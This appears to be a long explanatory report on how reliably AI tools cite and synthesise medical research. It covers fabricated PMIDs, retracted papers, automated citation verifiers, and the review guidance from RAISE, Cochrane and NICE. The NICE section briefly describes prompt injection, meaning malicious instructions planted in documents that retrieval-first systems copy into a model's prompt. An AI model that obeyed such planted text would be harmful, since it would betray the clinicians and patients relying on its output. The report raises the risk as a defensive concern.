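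Of the faulty references, 77% had a valid PMID that led to a completely different article, and only 0.6% were pure inventions. If the three models supplied similar numbers of references, about one in 700 of all references was invented and nearly one in five carried another paper's PMID.

Yesil Science presents these errors as papers "cited for claims they never actually made". That is a little misleading, because the error is in the PMID, and the correct PMID may belong to a paper that does support the claim, as in the vaccine example. Software that copies the identifier from the search results would prevent most of these errors. The study's figures, as Yesil Science gives them, don't include cases where the paper is correctly identified but doesn't support the sentence.

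The error rates are also much higher than the 3.0% that Liu and colleagues found when chatbots with search listed clinical studies. Writing a long review with a PMID for every reference is probably harder, because the model may write many of the references some time after reading the search results.

### References that exist and references that help

*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three questions about a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader intends to do. Many evaluations of medical AI test only whether the source exists.

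In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested OpenEvidence, a search-based AI tool for clinicians. They gave it 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers, an average of 33 per prompt. They confirmed no fabricated references and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most of the references were recent and came from high-impact journals.

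With no fabrications among 4,979 citations, the true rate for prompts like these is probably below 0.06% (3 / 4,979, a standard approximation for the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). This is strong evidence that a search-based product can nearly eliminate invented references. But Lotan and colleagues say they didn't test whether the references support the tool's clinical claims. In the audit by Jeong, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 also had almost no dead identifiers, yet 13% and 20% of their real citations, respectively, didn't support the claim. Showing that a tool's references exist is therefore little evidence that they support its claims. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 studies, lists "interpretive errors despite accurate citations" among the tool's limitations.

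A retraction would not change any of the three citation rates, because the retracted text still matches the sentence that cites it. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. Ten of the papers were among the most cited retracted papers ever. For each paper, they asked every tool to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarise the paper, state whether it was retracted and explain why.

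ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools built for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) didn't get all five right for any paper. In the overviews and article lists, Microsoft Copilot included the retracted paper without a warning least often (2 of 15 cases) and SciSpace most often (8 of 15).

A tool may have a low count here because it was cautious or because it never found the paper. The results for direct questions are more informative, because those prompts named the paper and asked about its retraction, and most of the tools still gave wrong or incomplete answers. These were free versions from mid-2025, and newer or paid versions may do better.

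## Can software check the citations?

Software can check citations cheaply and in bulk, but its results on biomedical papers differ from human labels about a quarter of the time. It is fairly good at catching off-topic papers and much worse at catching on-topic papers that don't support the sentence. That makes it useful for choosing which citations a person should read, but risky as the only check.

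### Splitting, fetching and judging

A verifier splits a text into claims. It then fetches the source cited for each claim and checks whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or gives too little information to tell.

To split a text correctly, the program has to work out which words each citation covers. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool for peer reviewers. When a sentence cites one paper for its first half and another for its second, the tool checks each half only against the paper cited for it, because neither paper would support the whole sentence.

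When one citation covers several facts, the verdict also depends on how the software combines the results for each fact. *BioACE* (Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026) describes the software that produces the automatic scores in the BioGen contest. One of its methods lists the separate facts in a sentence and in an abstract, then compares the lists. As the paper describes it, a sentence counts as supported if at least one of its facts has support, but as neutral if at least one lacks it. "Drug X cut hospital admissions by 20% and caused few side effects" would therefore count as both if the abstract reported only admissions. The prompt given to the model asks for support for every fact, which is the safer rule.

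Splitting an answer into separate facts can also help to correct it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* reports that checking each fact against sources improved small models' answers the most. Larger models improved about as much with a simpler method, revising their own answers.

### Med-V1 and its training data

Med-V1, the small verifier that judged citations in the test of seven citation instructions, learned its task from synthetic examples. Jin and colleagues produced them in four steps:

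1. They sampled one million PubMed articles and had GPT-4o-mini write two claims for each, one that the article supports and one that it refutes.
2. A search program found the ten most relevant PubMed articles for each claim.
3. Three language models compared claims with these articles and voted on how far each article supported the claim, on the same scale from −2 to +2.
4. The team trained two models, each with three billion parameters, on the resulting 1.5 million examples.

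About 38% of the examples show agreement, 36% are neutral and 25% show contradiction. To check the labels, three people with biomedical training scored 100 examples separately and then settled their disagreements. The synthetic labels matched the agreed answers in 74 cases, while the three annotators' first answers matched them in 54, 57 and 69. The labels seem about as good as one careful person's, though the 100 examples had all passed the vote and were probably clearer than average.

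Jin and colleagues then tested Med-V1 on 14,274 pairs of claims and articles from five existing datasets. Its two versions had average accuracies of 0.728 and 0.732, up from about 0.51 before training. Much larger models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, scored between 0.717 and 0.736. On these tests, then, a small verifier checks citations about as accurately as a much larger one, so a developer can run it on every citation.

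### Errors in the test sets

Models of very different sizes all score about 0.73, which is suspicious. To find out why, two annotators reviewed 100 errors from each version of Med-V1, 20 from each dataset.

| What the annotators found | Version built on Llama | Version built on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Med-V1's verdict was also acceptable | 62 | 65 |
| The claim was ambiguous or badly formed | 6 | 6 |
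| Med-V1 misread or missed evidence | 10 | 9 |
| Med-V1 read the evidence correctly but drew the wrong conclusion | 22 | 20 |

About 70% of the sampled errors came from disputable labels or bad claims. If the same were true of all the errors, Med-V1's real accuracy would be closer to 92% than 73%, because only 30% of its 27% error rate would remain.

That estimate is probably too generous. The annotators could see Med-V1's output, which may have persuaded them. They also reviewed only its errors, and some of its "correct" verdicts may have matched wrong labels. Still, the review shows that these test sets can't reliably distinguish a good verifier from a slightly better one. Jin and colleagues also warn against treating 0.73 as a limit on what verifiers can achieve, because real errors remain.

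In one disputed case, the claim was that four treatments reduce symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, but the source covered only two of them. The dataset's label was neutral, and Med-V1 chose partial agreement. That description is defensible, but the test merges partial agreement with full support. A developer who did the same would let through a sentence recommending two treatments that the source never mentions. Accepting only full support, a score of +2, would be safer but would block more good citations.

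### Agreement with doctors

Studies that compare software judges with doctors often report that the software agrees with doctors more than doctors agree with each other. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) reports this result for GPT-4 in SourceCheckup, the program that checked statements in chatbots' medical answers. HLTH (2026) reports a similar result for VeriFact, which checks statements against patients' records instead of research papers. VeriFact agreed with clinicians 93.2% of the time, and the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%.

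These comparisons can make the software look better than it is. GPT-4's verdicts were compared with the doctors' consensus, which is usually more reliable than any one doctor. Suppose three doctors each judge 90% of citations correctly and make independent errors. Any two of them will agree 82% of the time, but their majority verdict will be right 97% of the time. A program that is also right 90% of the time will agree with that majority on 88% of the citations. Because 88% is higher than 82%, the program appears to beat the doctors, although it is only as accurate as each of them.

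Doctors also upheld nearly all of the SourceCheckup flags they reviewed, but that doesn't show how many unsupported statements the program missed.

### Software and expert scores in BioGen

BioGen offers a better test because experts and software both scored the citations of the same 17 entries. The software, Llama-3.3, was given each sentence with the cited abstract and labelled the abstract as supporting, contradicting or neutral. The table shows six entries and the average of all 17, from the results in Gupta and colleagues' overview of the contest.

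| Entry | Relevant to the question, experts | Supports the sentence, experts | Supports the sentence, software |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAmsterdam, Llama 8B | 97.4% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| Dal, DeepSeek-R1 | 97.2% | 85.5% | 96.7% |
| HLTCOE, GPT-5 | 94.8% | 70.0% | 94.5% |
| GE HealthCare | 74.0% | 51.7% | 94.4% |
| Uniud, keyword search | 73.5% | 29.4% | 77.2% |
| Uniud, vector search | 50.1% | 22.6% | 41.1% |
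| Average of all 17 | 84.6% | 63.0% | 88.8% |

The software gave a higher support rate than the experts for every entry, by 6 to 48 percentage points. For the GPT-5 entry (hltbio-gpt5.searcher), the software accepted 94.49% of citations and the experts accepted 69.99%. Even if the software accepted every citation that the experts accepted, it must also have accepted about 82% of those they rejected.

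The contest's organisers observed that the automatic and expert scores aligned, and left a detailed analysis of the correlation for later. The two scores do put all 17 entries in a similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the scores themselves are far apart, and entries with nearly the same automatic score can get very different expert scores. The GPT-5 and GE HealthCare entries, for example, had almost equal automatic scores, but the experts scored them 18 points apart.

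Even the ranking may not be reliable elsewhere. In *BioACE*, Gupta and colleagues found that, for an earlier contest, rankings based on automatic citation labels correlated only weakly with those based on expert labels. The 2025 entries may have been easier to rank because their quality varied so much.

### Why the software was more lenient

The software may have been detecting mainly whether a paper was on the right topic. In the table, its support rate is on average much closer to the experts' relevance rate than to their support rate. GE HealthCare's entry doesn't fit this explanation, because the software accepted many citations there that the experts considered irrelevant.

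Partial support probably contributed too. In the post-traumatic stress disorder example from the earlier contest, the label was neutral because the source covered only two of the four treatments. A language model may well label such a case as support, particularly when its only choices are support, contradiction and neutral.

Tuning data can also make verifiers too lenient. Most citations in the *BioACE* data were good, so verifiers that turn a score into a verdict did best with the lowest possible threshold for support. A verifier can score well on such data while missing many of the bad citations.

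Fine-tuning and shorter evidence also helped little. With whole abstracts, Llama-3.3 had an F1 score of 76.6 out of 100 for yes-or-no verdicts. Fine-tuning raised it to 78.0, and giving the fine-tuned model only the sentence most similar to the claim raised it to 78.7. The experts may have made mistakes too, but random ones wouldn't explain a gap in the same direction for all 17 entries.

### Judges that share the writer's errors

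A judge may also repeat the mistake that produced a bad citation. If the writing model learned in training that drug X reduces admissions, it may read an inconclusive abstract as support, and a judge trained on similar text could easily make the same mistake. Bal and Puhan list this circularity as a known limitation of automatic scoring when one model both writes and judges.

The BioGen scores show no clear sign that the Llama judge favoured answers written by Llama. The software's support rate exceeded the experts' by an average of 22 points for the five entries labelled as using Llama 70B, and by 27 points for the other twelve. The comparison isn't a clean test, because the entries also differed in how they searched and in how much room their scores had to rise.

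*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* reports a more direct check, though on diagnoses instead of citations. A physician agreed with the model judge in 96.5% of 200 cases, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had made each diagnosis. Among 37 patients with a diagnosis from each source, the judge showed no bias toward either, but that is too few patients to rule out a modest one.

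Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and can reproduce the same misconceptions. Using a judge from a different developer still seems sensible, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors.

### Claims that depend on context

A sentence often makes little sense outside its paragraph, and it may contain material its citation was not meant to cover. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, address this by rewriting each claim before checking it, a step they call claim normalisation. For example, an invented sentence citing a trial of drug X might read: "Heart failure fills hospital beds, and drug X, which cut admissions by 20%, should become standard treatment."

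The method keeps only the part that the citation covers, rewrites it as a statement about the cited study, and joins any separate findings with "and". The result would be "The study found that drug X cut hospital admissions by 20%." A model then uses this sentence to find evidence in the full paper, and a classifier gives the verdict.

He and colleagues tested the method on 144 citations from library and information science, using 18 classifiers. They labelled each citation as accurate, a minor error or a major error. Rewriting improved the best result of every classifier. Average macro-F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.56 for the nine small trained classifiers and from 0.47 to 0.56 for the nine language models.

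Most of the benefit came from finding better evidence. GPT-5-mini found 50% of the sentences that human annotators had selected when it searched each paper with the original claim, and 64% when it used the rewritten claim. Keyword search with reranking also improved, from 38% to 45%, but the verdicts based on its results did not improve significantly.

However, average macro-F1 was still only 0.56 to 0.57 when people supplied both the rewritten claims and the evidence, though the best classifier reached 0.75. Finding the right passage is therefore not enough, because many classifiers still misjudge it.

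Rewriting could also hide errors in an AI summary. In the example, it removes the recommendation that drug X become standard treatment. That makes sense for checking whether one citation is accurate. But a grounding policy requires support for every claim, so the system should check the removed text separately instead of discarding it.

### Abstracts and full papers

Med-V1 was trained and tested on titles and abstracts. A verifier limited to abstracts can pass a claim whose caveats appear only in the full text, and it can flag a correct claim when the supporting result appears only in a table.

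Reading full papers would help with both errors, but software often can't get them. Mocan and colleagues tried to download 992 references from 23 papers in several fields. Their tool found the full text of 86% of the computer science references but only 35% of the biomedical ones, mostly because publishers charge for access.

Finding the evidence is also harder in a long document. The tool's top three passages included the evidence marked by annotators for 98% of abstracts, but for only 68% of full biomedical papers. If both biomedical rates applied to the same references, the tool would find the right full-text evidence for about 24% of them (0.35 × 0.68). A publisher or hospital with more subscriptions could do better.

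Even when the tool has the right passages, its measured accuracy depends on how the test treats partial support. On one biomedical dataset, the tool's accuracy with GPT-5.6 was 72% when "partially supported" counted as supported, but 32% when it counted as not enough information.

In a small test on eight complete manuscripts, the tool's verdicts matched those of a single annotator 71% of the time. When they differed, the tool was usually too strict, labeling as "partially supported" 25 of 118 claims that the annotator considered fully supported. BioGen's judge was too lenient, so developers can't assume that all verifiers err in the same direction.

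Some reviewers who tried the tool also found that it retrieved only the free opening pages of certain papers and then returned "not supported". It should have reported that it couldn't read the source.

### The value of a flag

A verifier's usefulness depends on how many of the citations are bad. In an invented example, 160 of 1,000 citations don't support their claims. A verifier catches 75% of these and wrongly flags 15% of the 840 good ones. Of its 246 flags, 120 are right and 126 are wrong. It passes the other 754 citations, of which 40 (5.3%) are bad.

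The same verifier gives quite different results with a better or worse writer. All the numbers here are invented.

| Bad citations in 1,000 | Flags | Flags that are right | Bad citations among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 174 | 17% | 1.2% |
| 160 | 246 | 49% | 5.3% |
| 400 | 390 | 77% | 16.4% |

A developer needs some idea of how often the writer makes mistakes to interpret a verifier's approval. Most flags are false alarms when mistakes are rare. When mistakes are common, most flags are right, but about one in six of the citations that pass is still bad.

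In the middle case, software that deleted every flagged citation would remove 126 good ones. If a person checked the flagged citations instead, they would keep the good ones and read 246 sources rather than 1,000. He and colleagues recommend using their system for this kind of screening, giving priority to serious errors and the most important claims. They estimate that it costs slightly more than one US cent per citation.

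The reviewer should also read a random sample of the citations that passed. In the middle case, a sample of 100 would contain about five bad ones. Finding 15 or 20 would be a clear sign that the verifier misses far more than its test scores suggest.

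## What can a fully cited synthesis still get wrong?

A synthesis can have a supporting source for every sentence and still mislead. Citation checks compare one sentence with one source at a time, so they can't detect a missing paper, a trial counted twice or a finding that later research has superseded. Suppose two trials of drug X found fewer hospital admissions and three found no difference. A summary that accurately reported only the first two would score 100% for both citation coverage and citation support.

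### Missing papers and missing points

Systems in the 2025 BioGen contest mostly cited relevant papers, but each cited only a small share of the known relevant papers. In the expert ratings that Gupta and colleagues report, document precision, the share of an entry's cited papers that were relevant to the question, was above 80% for 12 of the 17 entries. The highest document recall, the share of the known relevant papers that an entry cited, was 13.57%.

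The contest's rules partly explain the low recall. An answer could have at most 250 words, and each sentence could cite at most three papers. With sentences of about 20 words, that allows 12 sentences and 36 papers. If a question had a hypothetical 200 relevant papers, recall could be at most 18%. But every entry had the same limits, and the best entry's recall was six times the baseline's 2.26%, so most entries could have cited more.

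The answers also left out much of the necessary content. Experts marked the necessary sentences in all the entries' answers, and software sorted these sentences into ten groups per question by similarity of meaning. Completeness is the share of those groups that an answer covers. When only necessary sentences with supporting evidence were counted, the best entries scored 37.67% and the average was about 25%. The loosest count, which ignores support and includes borderline sentences, gave a best score of 54%. The word limit is a weaker explanation here, since 12 sentences could in principle cover all ten groups.

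A reader could easily miss these gaps. Uniud's keyword search entry scored 8.33% for completeness on the strict count, yet the experts accepted its answers to 29 of the 30 questions. An answer was acceptable if it at least partially addressed the question.

### Evidence against the claim

Omissions do the most harm when the missing papers disagree with the summary. In the contest's task of finding papers that contradict a given sentence, the best precision in the expert ratings was only 8.33%. That result came from the organisers' baseline, which ran a keyword search and used a small model to classify each result. In the automatic scoring, the best F1 score was 15.67 out of 100 for contradicting papers and 67.74 for supporting ones.

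These scores probably make the systems look worse than they are, because some of the sentences are uncontroversial, such as one describing cannabidiol as a chemical found in cannabis. The experts also assessed only 244 abstracts for ten questions.

Agents that search repeatedly can make the selection more lopsided. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that an agent's early findings change its later queries, the documents it picks and when it stops. An agent that finds two favourable trials of drug X might next search for how the drug produces its benefit and never find the other three trials, yet each of its citations could still be accurate.

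A developer could guard against this as Cochrane reviewers do, by registering the queries, databases and selection rules in advance. Software would then run the searches and apply the rules exactly as written. The queries should be worded neutrally, such as "drug X and hospital admissions", rather than as claims. The case for this in AI systems rests mostly on analogy with human reviews. A second search for contrary results also seems worthwhile, but the BioGen scores suggest that it would return many false alarms, which someone would have to check.

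### One trial in several papers

A clinical trial often produces a main report, then further papers on subgroups, side effects or longer follow-up. If a summary treats these as separate studies, it overstates how much evidence there is. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make this mistake.

In one case, GPT-5.5 was given the main report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, followed by either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial called ARISE. When asked which of the two additions was independent of the first report, it chose ARISE in all ten attempts. But in a separate task that required weighing the evidence, it marked the later STRIVE paper as independent confirmation in all five attempts. It made the same mistake with trials of an asthma drug and a kidney disease drug. It correctly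 identified exact repeats of a passage, so the problem was specific to different papers from the same trial.

Counting the same trial more than once can greatly change a conclusion. The small imaginary trial of drug X found 20% fewer admissions, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% fewer to 16% more. If a system pooled three papers from that trial as if they were three trials with the same result, the interval would shrink by a factor of √3 on the logarithmic scale, to between 35% fewer and 1% fewer. The result would become statistically significant even though no patients had been added.

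Krishna and colleagues also tried a remedy on two further cases, displaying the trial identifiers and telling the model to combine the evidence by trial. GPT-5.5's errors fell from four in five attempts to none in both cases, and it still gave credit to the trials that were independent. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, continued to make the error every time. Only five cases tested this error by itself, so we can't tell how common it is in practice.

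For small models at least, it would be safer for software to group the papers by trial before the model sees them. Trial registration numbers make this easy when the records include them. When they don't, a program called Aggregator can use PubMed metadata to find articles that probably come from the same trial.

### Weak and conflicting studies

Models also tend to take studies at face value. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews, so the models didn't have to search. The models answered 284 questions about whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with a treatment, and could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers' conclusions on 62.4% of the questions.

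The models did worst when the reviewers had judged the effect uncertain, often giving a definite answer instead. Accuracy also depended on whether the individual studies supported the reviewers' conclusion. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all of them did and 41% when none did. The latter can happen when several small trials each report a benefit but reviewers find them too badly run to trust. Part of this gap comes from the test itself, because it also used DeepSeek V3 to classify which conclusion each study supported. Still, prompting the models to consider study design and grade the evidence did not fix the problem.

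A synthesis can also be wrong because the evidence it cites is false. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested models on the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses. Every model accepted false evidence and used it to write a coherent but false conclusion. Even with ideal retrieval, the best model scored only 3.17 out of 5.

The most current results come from Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*. Their agents search the web to answer a Cochrane review's question, while software blocks the review itself and anything published after it. The prompt tells the agents to cite every claim from their search results, give more weight to better evidence and state its limits. Another model then splits the agent's conclusion into single facts and compares them with the review:

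precision = share of facts the review supports × (1 − share it contradicts)

recall = share of the facts in the review's conclusion that the agent covers

If an agent states 20 facts, of which the review supports 10 and contradicts 2, its precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If it covers 4 of the 10 facts in the review's conclusion, its recall is 0.4, and the F1 score that combines the two is 0.42.

The best model in September 2026 did about this well on 185 recent reviews.

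| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

A true fact that isn't in the review still lowers the agent's precision here, which penalises long answers. Low precision therefore doesn't mean that most of the statements were false. Low recall is harder to excuse, because the missing facts come from the reviewers' own conclusions.

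Most of the errors seem to arise after the search. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs from their agents and found faulty synthesis in 18, such as overstating the certainty of "very uncertain" evidence or inventing effect sizes. Six of the logs showed problems with searching or choosing sources. A good verifier should catch an invented effect size, but overstated certainty is harder to catch because the cited trial may well report the effect without warning that the evidence is uncertain.

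Commercial tools had similar trouble even when they could read the Cochrane reviews. In a test on 268 reviews, OpenEvidence had an F1 of 0.52 and covered about half of the facts in the reviewers' conclusions. Only 3% of its statements contradicted the reviews, but each answer contained nearly 30 facts, so half of the answers included at least one contradiction. Google's AI Overview had an F1 of 0.38, and 56% of its answers contained a contradiction.

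If a Cochrane review covers the question, a system can report the reviewers' GRADE rating instead of the model's own assessment of the evidence.

### Findings stated too broadly

A summary can easily turn "Drug X cut hospital admissions by 20% in patients over 75" into "Drug X reduces hospital admissions". In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for three such changes: dropping the number or group that limits a finding, moving the finding from the past tense to the present, and turning it into a recommendation.

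Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. With a plain prompt, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts contained one, and 80 did when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies. The Claude models overgeneralised least. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in expert summaries written for *NEJM Journal Watch*.

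The last of these tests took place in March 2025, so current models may behave differently. Some of the changes are also harmless. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" broadens the claim, but few doctors would treat a patient differently because of it. Omitting "in patients over 75" is much more serious.

Models may overgeneralise because they favour general statements. *Generics in science communication* reports that models rated scientific conclusions, including unqualified ones, more highly than both laypeople and experts did. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, may help. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. A developer could also require every finding to name the patients, the comparison and the outcome, which would make missing limits easier to notice. A verifier that accepts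 partial support would let many overgeneralised sentences through.

### Vitamin D and an outdated source

A source can support a claim completely and still be out of date. In 2017, Martineau and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* that, in a pooled analysis of trials, vitamin D supplements had a modest benefit in preventing acute respiratory infections. In 2025, Jolliffe and colleagues published an update in *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* with far more participants, and the benefit was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

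Both analyses give an odds ratio, and a ratio below 1 means infections were less common with vitamin D. The last column applies this ratio to a group in which 50 of 100 people would get an infection without supplements.

| Analysis | Trials pooled | Participants | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Infections per 100 people with vitamin D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 25 | About 11,000 | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.96) | 47 (45 to 49) |
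| 2025 | 40 | About 61,600 | 0.94 (0.88 to 1.00) | 48 (47 to 50) |

A summary could state that "vitamin D supplements reduce the risk of respiratory infections" and cite the 2017 paper. It would pass every citation check, because the paper exists, is relevant and supports the sentence. It would also pass a retraction check, because nothing was wrong with the paper when it came out.

A fair summary would be that any average benefit from vitamin D is small and could be zero. The two intervals overlap, and the update doesn't show that vitamin D has no effect. The update also reuses much of the same trial data, so it would be wrong to present the two papers as independent evidence.

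The obvious remedy is to search for newer reviews of the same question before citing an old one. Sorting by date alone isn't enough, because a small new trial shouldn't displace a large pooled analysis.

### Errors inside the sources

Some published papers cite sources that don't exist. Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in about 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and February 2026, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. According to CIDRAP, one in 2,828 papers had fabricated references in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025. The team suspects language models but doesn't rule out other causes, such as paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts.

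Fabricated references are still rare, at about one in 24,000 of those checked. But the rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, and a summary may well cite a review for a claim that the review itself supports with an invented source. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

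Published papers also misreport real sources. Jin and colleagues ran their verifier, Med-V1, on about 57,000 single-citation statements from 6,152 clinical guideline articles. It flagged about 5% as contradicted by the cited paper's title and abstract. Two annotators reviewed 100 of these flags and confirmed 32 as misattributions, 17 of them about how well a treatment works. One guideline stated that leg exercises before knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery. The trial it cited had found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks.

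If about a third of all the flags are right, roughly 1.5% of the statements contradict their source. The true share could be higher, because the verifier may have missed some contradictions. An AI summary that accurately repeats such a statement and cites the guideline would look fully supported. If the summary cited the original trial instead, checking the claim against it would expose the error.

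### Retracted papers

A model can't reliably identify retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles, with no internet access. In 82% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, they wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted.

Gaps in training data may be one reason. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 48% of the retracted health and biology papers on the study's list. For 79% of a sample of these papers, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction.

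The problem carries over into what models write. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers and never mentioned the retractions or concerns. In another, three chatbots used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. The paper proposes a score for this:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited without a warning / all citations that support a claim)

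A summary with 20 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted trial, would score 0.95 even if that trial were the only evidence for the main finding. A developer should therefore block or label each retracted paper instead of relying on the average.

Looking up each paper's retraction status works much better than asking a model. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* took a random sample of papers retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, a public index of research. OpenAlex correctly marked 392 of those as retracted. Recent retractions may not appear there yet. The system should look up the status when it answers, because a journal can retract a paper after the system has stored a copy.

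Indirect use is harder to catch. Of those 397 papers, 212 were cited by at least one later work a year or more after retraction. Some of those citations may be warnings, but a review that pools a retracted trial with sound ones carries no retraction notice of its own. To detect the problem, software would have to check the reference list of every review it cites, and someone would then have to work out whether the review's conclusion holds without the retracted trial.

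## What do review bodies require, and do readers check the sources?

Organisations that publish medical reviews hold authors responsible for errors an AI tool introduces and expect them to disclose and justify its use. Their position statements rely on people to check the output, and don't require the tool to search first, decline to answer or cite every claim. But doctors seem to be bad at spotting false research from the text alone, so checking may achieve little unless someone opens the sources.

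### The joint position of four review organisations

The main guidance is RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). Thomas and Hair report in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that the project began with an online survey that drew 164 responses, and that more than 30 authors have since joined. The first version appeared in September 2024. The guidance now consists of three papers on the duties of each role, how to build and evaluate tools, and how to choose and use them.

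In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence published a joint position based on RAISE. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr et al., 2025) states that an author "is accountable for the content, methods, and findings" of a review, including the decision to use AI. Authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity.

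Authors should declare any AI that "makes or suggests judgements". This includes deciding which studies qualify, extracting data, assessing bias, rating certainty with GRADE and drafting text on the overall strength of the evidence. Help with spelling or grammar generally doesn't count. For each declared use, authors should report:

- the tool's name, version and date of use
- what they used it for, and which parts of the review it affected
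- evidence that it is sound and suitable for this particular review
- any interests they have in the tool, and who funded it
- its limitations and their possible effect

Where practical, they should also publish their prompts and the tool's outputs, and describe how they verified those outputs.

Flemyng and colleagues also ask developers to publish how their tools work, how they were tested and where they fall short. Their statement describes current AI development as often opaque about limitations, but responsibility still stays with the authors.

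In rapid reviews, one person often screens the abstracts alone, with an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. Flemyng and colleagues suggest that AI could reduce that risk by acting as a second reviewer.

### NICE's position

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) evaluates treatments and writes guidance for the health service in England. Its *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* covers evidence that manufacturers and other organisations submit to NICE. The submitting organisation remains accountable for everything in the submission. It should declare its use of AI, explain why it chose the method and report what people contributed. If a more explainable method might be robust enough, the organisation should present that method first.

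NICE also wants evidence of protection against prompt injection, in which someone plants malicious instructions in text that a model will process. Retrieval-first systems are exposed to this risk because they copy outside documents into the prompt.

NICE last reviewed this position in August 2024 (NICE, 2024), so it is fairly old for this field. NICE's *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation* sets a March 2027 deadline for its replacement, a framework on AI in evidence generation, synthesis and review.

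### Uses that RAISE accepts and rejects

RAISE sorts uses of AI into five categories: acceptable, acceptable with human verification, acceptable after validation within the review, exploratory or supplementary only, and not acceptable. Verification means people check the outputs, while validation means testing whether the tool performs well enough on the particular review. Flemyng writes in *Right tool, right job*, Cochrane's guide to choosing AI tools, that every tool based on a language model currently needs either verification or validation.

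Nested Knowledge, a company that sells software for systematic reviews, has published its own reading of the April 2026 version. The company has no affiliation with RAISE and warns that its interpretation may be wrong. This is how Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* describes the guidance on language models and similar tools:

| Task | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Searching | Use for scoping, or to supplement a conventional search |
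| Screening studies | Validate within the review |
| Extracting data | Have people review the outputs, and test the tool on the topic |
| Assessing bias | Supplement human appraisal, with a high risk of hallucination |
| Summarising simple elements of one study | Suitable |
| Interpreting results or summarising across studies | Not recommended |
| Pooling results across studies | Not acceptable |

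The row on summarising across studies describes what most AI summaries of medical literature do. Thomas and Hair object that "Summarisation is not synthesis". In their view, a synthesis requires someone to consider whether the studies can validly be combined and to test whether the result is robust, and a language model does neither when it summarises text, even if it cites its sources.

A grounding policy doesn't answer this objection, because an accurate citation for each of five trials doesn't show that it makes sense to combine them. The objection could weaken as models improve, but the agents that Jung and colleagues tested in September 2026 still overstated the certainty of evidence. An author could presumably still start from an AI draft and check all of it, since Thomas and Hair list text drafting among the uses that need human verification.

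The guidance on searching is stricter than a search-first rule. According to Nested Knowledge, some AI search tools have returned fewer than half of the studies that a conventional search found. A system could search before every answer and still miss many of the studies a systematic review needs.

### How good is good enough?

Flemyng acknowledges that there is no agreed standard for how well an AI tool must perform. Cochrane is trying out minimum performance levels in CESAR, a study that compares AI tools with conventional methods across roughly 15 review updates. The study drops a tool if its estimated performance is too low, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval falls below a higher target.

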